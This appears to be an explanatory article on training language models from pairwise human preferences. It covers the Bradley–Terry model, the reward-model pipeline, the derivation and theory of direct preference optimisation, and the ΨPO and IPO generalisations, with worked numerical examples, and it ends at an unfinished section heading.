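# Learning from pairwise preferences without a reward model: direct preference optimisation, its general theory and its regularised variants

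## What is learning from pairwise preferences?

Learning from pairwise preferences means training a model on human judgements of the form "answer A is better than answer B", so that it becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, when a model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably produce the answer a user would want. They use comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one.

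A language model can be trained from comparisons in two ways. The older approach, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the comparisons to fit a separate reward model, which assigns numerical scores, and then trains the language model to score well. The newer approach trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023. The mathematics of the newer approach builds on that of the older one, so the older one comes first here.

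### Comparisons and the people who make them

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. Each choice took them three to five seconds on average. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model, the model it started from and the human-written originals, and hired labellers to pick the better of two. Their public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

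To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt at once (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Because these comparisons are far from independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, and they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together in one training batch.

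However the preferences are collected, the result is a list of preference pairs (x, yw, yl), where x is a prompt, yw is the preferred response and yl is the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the usual format, because it is simple and fits naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone, which is a reason to ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten. Christiano's team likewise found comparisons easier for people in some domains. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the two approaches on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They generated work products at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, then had practising attorneys judge them both by pairwise comparison and against a detailed scoring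 rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The lead was much smaller for individual judgements (0.669 against 0.542 on a win-rate measure), so a good part of the advantage seems to appear only when many comparisons are pooled.

Comparison also has drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), on language models as judges, notes that showing two answers side by side magnifies unimportant differences such as tone, and that the resulting preferences can form cycles. The format also affects how responses are ranked. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the scores annotators gave to two responses together implied a different ordering from the scores they gave to each response separately in 58% of 500 comparisons. And a choice between two answers shows which one is preferred,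 but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger.

### Three policies and one probability

A policy, written π(y|x), is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

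π(y|x) = ∏t π(yt | x, y<t),

where yt is the t-th token and y<t stands for the tokens before it.

The reference policy, πref, is a fixed starting model that the trained policy should stay close to. It is usually the same language model after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples of good answers. The sampling policy, μ, is the distribution that produced the compared responses. It can be the same as πref, but often is not. Stiennon's μ was a mixture of several models and human writers, and anyone who reuses a public dataset is using responses sampled from someone else's model. The distinction matters because the labels carry direct information only about responses that μ produces.

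The preference probability p(y ≻ y'|x) is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y'. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over raters h:

p(y ≻ y'|x) = E_h[ 1 if h prefers y to y' given x, otherwise 0 ].

Under this definition, each rater may have a fixed preference, and the randomness comes from which rater is asked. If 80 of 100 raters would choose y, then p = 0.8.

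A preference dataset contains draws from the preference probability p, usually one per pair, rather than p itself. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several opinions on each pair and had to discard most of one source dataset because most of its comparisons had a single labeller. An estimate of p from one label is always 0 or 1, whatever the true value. A pair with p = 0.8 is recorded as "y wins" four times in five and as "y' wins" one time in five, and neither record shows that opinion was split. Even with five raters per pair, all five would choose y about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

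Raters often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, the rate expected of independent raters if every pair had a preference probability of about 0.84. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that, unusually, have three to five labels per pair. Even with ties and slight preferences excluded, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Carelessness explains little of this, since more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, level of detail or a prompt with more than one sensible reading.

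### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a single number, its reward r(x, y), and takes the preference probability to depend only on the difference:

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward of y is 1.386 higher than that of y'. Then e^(−1.386) = 0.25, and the probability that y is preferred is p = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, here log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 = 1.386. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a gap of 4.6 gives p = 0.99, and no finite gap gives p = 1.

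Elo ratings in chess use the same construction, as Christiano and colleagues note. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In both cases, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

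The model makes strong predictions about pairs nobody has compared. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, the gaps add up to 2.77, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.94. It also doesn't allow for raters making mistakes on obvious cases. Christiano's team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

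### The reward-model pipeline

The pipeline has two stages, after supervised fine-tuning has produced πref. In the first, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to minimise the logistic loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, yw) − r(x, yl) ) ],

where E is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset. If the reward model puts yw ahead by 1.386, the pair costs −log 0.8 = 0.22. If it puts yw behind by the same amount, the pair costs −log 0.2 = 1.61. Training pushes the two rewards apart in the direction of the label, and hardest where the order is wrong.

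If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, because the occasional contrary labels stop the gaps between scores from growing too large. In practice this may not happen. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models gave similar gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every individual label.

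The second stage trains the policy. Its objective is

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ πref), with y drawn from π,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ πref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log( π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses to which πref gives little probability. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement: a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. (Some papers write τ or λ.)

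Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. They instead use reinforcement learning, which involves generating responses, scoring them and shifting probability towards the ones that scored well. This early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which requires a lot of compute. For Stiennon and colleagues' model of 6.7 billion parameters, this stage alone took about 320 GPU-days.

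### The best policy in closed form

The second-stage objective has an exact solution, and much of the theory of direct methods starts from it. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σy π(y)·r(y) − β·Σy π(y)·log( π(y)/πref(y) ).

Divide by β, write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β), and gather everything under one logarithm:

J(π)/β = −Σy π(y)·log( π(y) / [πref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

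The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z = Σy πref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) and divide by it:

π*(y) = πref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* back into the previous line gives

J(π)/β = −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z.

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π*, or in short

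π*(y) ∝ πref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The best policy is the reference policy πref with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. A response with probability zero under πref keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

The effect of a given reward gap depends on β. Suppose two responses have rewards 1.386 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the weights are e^1.386 = 4 and 1, so π* gives the better response probability 0.8. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, the weights are 4¹⁰ (about a million) and 1, and the better response gets 0.999999. If the reference policy instead gives the better response only 0.01, β = 1 raises its probability to about 0.04, because the reference policy still outweighs the reward, while β = 0.1 raises it to 0.9999.

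The exact formula alone does not replace reinforcement learning in practice, because it requires Z, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Z could be estimated from a sample of responses drawn from πref, but a few rare, high-scoring responses can make up most of the sum, and the sample will probably miss them. At β = 0.1, a single extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that estimating Z takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly. The paper's DPO loss avoids computing Z by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which makes Z cancel.

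### What the pipeline takes for granted

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in the pipeline. The first is that scalar rewards can replace pairwise preferences, and the second is that the reward model generalises to responses it was not trained on. They argue that DPO avoids the second but still relies heavily on the first.

The first can fail even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these proportions, Bradley–Terry would need A's reward to exceed B's by log 2, B's to exceed C's by log 2, and C's to exceed A's by log 2, which is impossible. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair,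 although the true probability of the majority preference is 2/3. Averaging over raters does not rule out such cycles, though how often they occur in real preferences is a separate question.

The second approximation matters because the policy changes during training, and its new responses may be unlike any the labellers compared. Stiennon's results are encouraging for modest changes. A reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts agreed with labellers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The team also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation.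 At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

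## How does direct preference optimisation (DPO) remove the reward model?

DPO keeps the pipeline's reward, Bradley–Terry likelihood and KL penalty, but writes the reward in terms of the policy, so fitting the reward to the comparisons also trains the policy. Rafailov and colleagues call this a change of variables.

### From the best policy back to its reward

Start from the closed-form optimum for a reward r, with the prompt x restored because each prompt has its own normalising sum Z(x):

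π*(y|x) = πref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Take the logarithm of both sides:

log π*(y|x) = log πref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Then multiply by β and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).

This formula inverts the original one, expressing the reward in terms of its best policy. The first term on the right is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any response, token by token. The second term contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every response to the prompt.

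Now substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for a preference pair:

p(yw ≻ yl|x) = σ( r(x, yw) − r(x, yl) )

= σ( β·log( π*(yw|x)/πref(yw|x) ) + β·log Z(x) − β·log( π*(yl|x)/πref(yl|x) ) − β·log Z(x) )

= σ( β·log( π*(yw|x)/πref(yw|x) ) − β·log( π*(yl|x)/πref(yl|x) ) ).

The two Z terms cancel, because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards.

What remains describes the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts π until the recorded labels are as likely as possible. With the margin

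h = log( π(yw|x)/πref(yw|x) ) − log( π(yl|x)/πref(yl|x) ),

the loss is

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β·h ) ].

The DPO loss is the reward model's logistic loss with β·log( π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) in place of r(x, y). This term is the implicit reward, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if β is positive and πref gives every response a probability above zero, any reward can be replaced by one of this form that predicts the same preferences and has the same best policy. The replacement is the original reward minus β·log Z(x), which by the formula above equals β·log( π*(y|x)/πref(y|x) ). In the earlier example with rewards 1.386 and 0, β = 1 and an even reference policy, Z = 0.5·4 + 0.5·1 = 2.5 and log Z = 0.916, so the shifted rewards are 0.470 and −0.916, and the gap between them is still 1.386. They equal log(0.8/0.5)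 and log(0.2/0.5), where 0.8 and 0.2 are the best policy's probabilities. The log Z(x) term also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings.

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code. For each preference pair, it uses the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference policy πref. Because πref never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance. Training doesn't require generating text or running a reward model. Ideally, the compared responses come from πref. When the model that generated the responses was unavailable, Rafailov's team first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as πref, to bring πref closer to the distribution that the data came from.

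### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Setting z = β·h gives the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

∇L_DPO = −β·E[ σ(−β·h)·( ∇log π(yw|x) − ∇log π(yl|x) ) ].

The reference policy is fixed, so it has no gradient and enters only through h. A step of gradient descent pushes the log-probability of yw up and that of yl down. The factor σ(−β·h) sets how hard it pushes. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong outcome, "yl beats yw". When training starts, π equals πref, every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight approaches 1 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and 0 for a pair that it ranks confidently right. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with yw and yl exchanged, which would push hardest on the pairs already in the right order. The formula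 in the main text is the correct one.)

The weight matters in practice. The DPO paper also reports results for unlikelihood training, which raises log π(yw|x) and lowers log π(yl|x) without the weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. The paper attributes this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing log π(yl|x) down indefinitely. In DPO, the weight reduces this pressure as the margin grows.

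### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference policy gives yw a probability of 0.01 and yl a probability of 0.04. (Real responses of any length have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) After some training, the policy gives each of them 0.02. The probability of yw has doubled and that of yl has halved, so

h = log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4 = 1.386.

With β = 1, the implicit reward gives yw a win probability of σ(1.386) = 0.8. The loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223 and the weight is σ(−1.386) = 0.2. The table also shows the starting point and a policy that has moved equally far in the wrong direction, and includes results for β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper.

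| Policy | π(yw) | π(yl) | h | Loss, β = 1 | Weight, β = 1 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Moved towards yw | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 0.20 | 0.626 | 0.47 |
| Moved towards yl | 0.005 | 0.08 | −1.386 | 1.609 | 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.53 |

At β = 0.1, the weight is nearly the same for all three policies. It falls to 0.2 only when h reaches 13.86, where the odds of yw against yl have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. In a long response, this growth requires only a small change per token. If yw has 100 tokens and accounts for the whole change, the average log-probability of its tokens rises by about 0.14.

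Conflicting labels make the margin settle at a finite value. If a share p of raters prefers yw, their labels push the margin up with total weight p·σ(−β·h), and the contrary labels push it down with total weight (1−p)·σ(β·h). These weights are equal when σ(β·h) = p, so β·h settles at the log-odds of p. For p = 0.8 and β = 1, this is 1.386, as in the second row of the table. Although four in five raters prefer yw, the optimal policy is equally likely to produce yw and yl, because the reference policy favoured yl by four to one. The closed-form optimum for a reward gap of 1.386 gives the same answer.

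### When DPO and the pipeline share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model have the same optimal policy even when this assumption is false, as long as some finite reward function minimises the reward-model loss.

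To prove this, let π_r be the best policy under reward r. By the algebra above, the reward-model loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r, whatever the true preference probabilities are. Any policy over the responses that πref can produce is also the best policy for its own implicit reward. So if r minimises the reward-model loss, π_r minimises the DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower reward-model loss than r. By the same reasoning, if a policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward minimises the reward-model loss, so the pipeline could return that policy.

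The argument holds only if the reward function and the policy can take any values, because it converts each into the other. DPO and the reward-model pipeline must also use the same reference policy, the same β and the same comparisons, and the pipeline must solve its policy optimisation stage exactly.

For the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers equal rewards, so the pipeline returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO's loss is also lowest at the reference policy, where every margin is zero. The two methods therefore make the same mistake here, and their equivalence is not evidence that either represents the preferences well. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms the equivalence for populations of raters with differing preferences, and adds that DPO's β need not match how noisily the raters choose.

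The equivalence can hold even when the models are restricted. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a version without a reference policy that assumes only that the reward models can express exactly the rewards that the available policies imply.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the equivalence in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that it holds only if the pipeline's optimal policy gives yw a higher probability than yl on every pair in the dataset. As the worked example shows, that condition can fail when the reference policy favours yl strongly enough. To prove the condition necessary, they give a pair one fixed label and show that a policy with a larger margin than the pipeline's optimum has a lower DPO loss. But with one fixed label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whether or not their condition holds. Their proof therefore concerns a loss with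 no minimiser, a case that Proposition 4 excludes, so it does not refute the proposition.

Yang and colleagues rightly warn, though, that a falling DPO loss means the policy favours yw more than the reference policy did, and that the policy may still prefer yl. They acknowledge that the pipeline's optimum can also favour yl, but add that DPO may get stuck there because the gradient's weight shrinks before yw becomes as likely as yl. How serious this is depends on β. If the reference policy favours yl by 99 to 1, the weight when the two responses become equally likely is 0.01 for β = 1, but 0.39 for β = 0.1.

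### What the equivalence leaves out

Real models cannot represent every reward or every policy. When the reward model and the policy are restricted in different ways, DPO can give different results from reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. Which method does better depends largely on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited in what it can represent.

One problem with a limited dataset is that the comparisons may leave the optimum undetermined. Suppose πref spreads its probability evenly over three responses and raters only ever compare the first two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this case to show that their own squared loss has infinitely many minimisers. The same is true of DPO, because both losses depend only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so the third can take any value. In the pipeline, the reward of the third response is also undetermined.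 In practice, these values depend on how each network generalises, and a reward model and a policy trained on the same pairs may generalise differently.

Both methods also treat the estimated reward as if it were exact, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. In their example, two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. The response with the more certain estimate is the more sensible choice, but DPO and the pipeline both favour the other one.

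DPO can also need more data than a method that trains a reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features and both methods can represent the right answer. After n samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity reduces its error to about k·log d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. DPO has trouble exploiting the sparsity because a sparse reward need not correspond to sparse policy parameters.

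The equivalence also applies only to the policies that the two methods converge to. Shi and colleagues note that, even with adequate models on both sides, the methods follow different paths and converge at different speeds. The pipeline scores responses that the current policy generates, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. If training stops early, the two methods may not produce the same policy.

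Finally, the shared optimum may not exist. If a response wins every comparison it appears in, no finite reward is optimal for it, and Proposition 4 does not apply. This happens for every preferred response in a dataset where each response appears in only one pair with one label.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, used models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In the first, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, ahead even of PPO trained directly on the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, the gap reflects how well each optimised it. In the second, DPO trained a summariser on Stiennon's Reddit comparisons,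 with β = 0.5. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The third experiment used single-turn dialogues from an Anthropic dataset and a model of 2.8 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat the compute-intensive method of drawing 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This is weaker evidence against the pipeline, because the team's only PPO model for this task, a publicly available one, did no better than the untrained base model. The team also saw DPO's win rate dip slightly late in training and asked whether this was over-optimisation.

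## What is the general objective behind these methods?

DPO and the reward-model pipeline both start from a scalar reward. In 2023 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed starting from the preference probabilities instead. Their objective, ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation), contains a function Ψ that turns a preference probability into a score, and different choices of Ψ give different methods. Choosing the log-odds gives DPO and the pipeline, as long as preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, DPO instead ranks responses by how often they win on average.

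### The objective and its solution

For a fixed prompt, ΨPO is

maximise over π: E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ) ] − β·KL(π ‖ πref), with y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ.

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. The policy produces the response y, and the sampling policy μ produces the response y' that y is compared with. If Ψ(p) = p, the first term is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the policy's response to μ's.

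The opponents don't depend on π, so one can average over them first. Give each response the score

g(y) = E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ) ], with y' drawn from μ.

The objective is then Σy π(y)·g(y) − β·KL(π ‖ πref), which is the second stage of the pipeline with g in place of the reward. The earlier derivation of the best policy carries over without change:

π*(y) ∝ πref(y)·exp( g(y)/β ).

The normalising sum cancels when two responses are compared, so under the best policy the margin between them is their difference in score divided by β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p and derives its loss from this relation.

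Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that ΨPO avoids both of the pipeline's approximations, the scalar reward and the reward model's generalisation to new responses. This holds for the objective as written, because it contains the true preference probabilities. But training on a finite dataset still requires extrapolating to responses that nobody compared.

### Why the log-odds recover DPO and the pipeline

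Proposition 1 of the paper takes Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)) and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with some reward r. The log-odds function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so

Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ) = Ψ( σ( r(y) − r(y') ) ) = r(y) − r(y').

Averaging over opponents gives g(y) = r(y) − E[ r(y') ]. The second term is the same for every y, so normalising the policy cancels it and leaves π*(y) ∝ πref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). This is the optimal policy for the pipeline, and therefore also for DPO.

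Changing μ would shift every score by the same amount, so the choice of opponents makes no difference here. With another Ψ, or when Bradley–Terry does not hold, the opponents can change the gaps between scores.

### What different choices of Ψ reward

Suppose one response's preference probability against every opponent rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and another's rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The table shows how much each response's score rises under three choices of Ψ. The third choice is the log-odds, calculated after raising probabilities below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowering those above 0.95 to 0.95.

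| Ψ | Rise from 0.50 to 0.60 | Rise from 0.98 to 0.99 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.405 | 0.703 | None |
| Identity | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Clipped log-odds | 0.405 | 0 | 2.94 |

After the first improvement, ten more raters in every hundred prefer the response, compared with one more after the second. But under the log-odds, the second improvement adds 1.7 times as much to the score. With β = 1, the second doubles the response's weight in the best policy, while the first multiplies it by 1.5. Under the identity, each additional rater adds the same amount to the score.

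If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the log-odds should behave this way, because a response that wins 99% of the time has a much higher reward than one that wins 98%. But this difference in win rates is hard to measure. Even with 200 labels for a pair, an estimate near 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the difference, and most preference datasets have one label per pair.

An advantage of using the identity for Ψ is that a single label, recorded as 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p), since its expected value is p. For a curved Ψ, no score computed from one label is unbiased, because the score takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1−p, which makes its expected value linear in p.

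Clipping the log-odds leaves them unchanged when preferences are close and limits the influence of lopsided ones. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and beyond it the score no longer distinguishes near-unanimous preferences from unanimous ones. The identity and the clipped log-odds both have a maximum, but the plain log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1, which is why DPO can override its KL penalty when preferences are deterministic.

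### When the Bradley–Terry model fails

Proposition 1 needs the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Winata and colleagues also note in their survey. To see what DPO does without it, suppose that both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ and that labels are unlimited. The reward-model loss is then

L(r) = −Σa,b μ(a)·μ(b)·p(a ≻ b)·log σ( r(a) − r(b) ).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero. Working it out and dividing by μ(a) gives

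Σb μ(b)·σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σb μ(b)·p(a ≻ b).

The right-hand side is the average win rate of a, which is the probability that a beats a random opponent from μ, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts. The fitted model therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Let F(t) = Σb μ(b)·σ( t − r(b) ). The left-hand side is F(r(a)). F is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a has a higher fitted reward than b exactly when its average win rate is higher.

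Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result for uniformly sampled pairs in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and show that it still holds when large rewards are penalised. They point out that the average win rate is, up to rescaling, the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their position in each voter's ranking.

If the loss has a finite minimum, DPO's implicit reward is this same fitted reward, up to a constant. Under DPO's optimal policy, the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under πref is therefore higher for responses with a higher average win rate. If πref is uniform, the policy itself ranks responses by average win rate. IPO's score g is the average win rate, so the optimal DPO and IPO policies order responses by this ratio in the same way but differ in how far they move from πref.

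### Three responses that separate the objectives

Suppose raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.99, response 1 to response 3 with probability 0.2, and response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.5. Each response is equally common under μ.

| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.563 | 1.070 |
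| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.337 | −1.532 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.462 |

Response 1 has the highest average log-odds because of its near-unanimous win over response 2. Response 3 has the highest average win rate and is the only response that no other beats by a majority. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best policies are as follows.

| Objective | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
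|---|---|---|---|
| ΨPO with log-odds | 0.618 | 0.046 | 0.336 |
| DPO | 0.393 | 0.146 | 0.461 |
| IPO | 0.353 | 0.281 | 0.366 |

At β = 0.1, ΨPO with log-odds gives response 1 a probability of 0.998, while DPO gives response 3 a probability of 0.83. DPO is therefore ΨPO with log-odds only when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO's answer comes from the Bradley–Terry fit, which predicts probabilities of 0.73, 0.46 and 0.24 for the three pairs, when the true probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0.5. All three predictions are far off, but each response's average win rate is exactly right. DPO is equivalent to ΨPO with log-odds applied to these fitted probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the fit more generally as the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true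 pairwise probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If response 2 made up more than 38% of the samples, response 1's win rate would be high enough for both DPO and IPO to favour response 1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth and DPO favours the first, and they attribute this to the first beating the second with probability 0.99. Their table of preferences doesn't support this explanation. If μ is uniform, the fourth response has both the highest average win rate (0.69 against 0.50 for the first) and the highest average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60). DPO's exact optimum would therefore favour the fourth response too, so the reported difference must come from something else in the experiment, such as which comparisons were sampled or how the training ran.

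### When does Bradley–Terry hold?

Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for each pair are the ratio of their numbers. The odds around any loop of three responses must therefore multiply to 1. In the case above, the odds of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 are 99, 1 and 4, which multiply to 396.

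Bradley–Terry holds automatically if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two different distributions. Developers can arrange this by taking every preferred response from a good generator and every rejected one from a bad generator. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. However, this reward reflects the differences between the two generators, which may include habits of style that raters don't care about.

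A different line of work replaces Bradley–Terry with a broader theory of human choice. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines such a theory with the theory of proper losses, which are lowest on average when the estimated probability is the true one. Raters in this framework may decline to choose, so the probabilities of the two outcomes can sum to less than 1. The main result is that any valid pair of reward and loss functions is compatible with any of the choice models the framework allows, and the loss need not be convex. A developer therefore doesn't have to assume Bradley–Terry to justify a DPO-like loss. The result also implies that deriving a loss from a model of human choice is little evidence that it is better than another loss.

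Their framework still imposes a consistency condition on preferences that the three-response case breaks. Because response 1 beats response 2 more often than it loses, the condition requires response 1 to do at least as well as response 2 against response 3. But response 1 beats response 3 20% of the time, while response 2 beats it 50% of the time. ΨPO does not impose this condition and accepts any table of preference probabilities.

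*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) presents a tool, Opal, that either reduces two objectives to a common form or produces a counterexample showing they differ. The paper concludes that much of the variety among preference objectives comes from rephrasing a few underlying ones. The three-response case is a counterexample of this kind for DPO and the log-odds version of ΨPO.

### Is the average win rate the right target?

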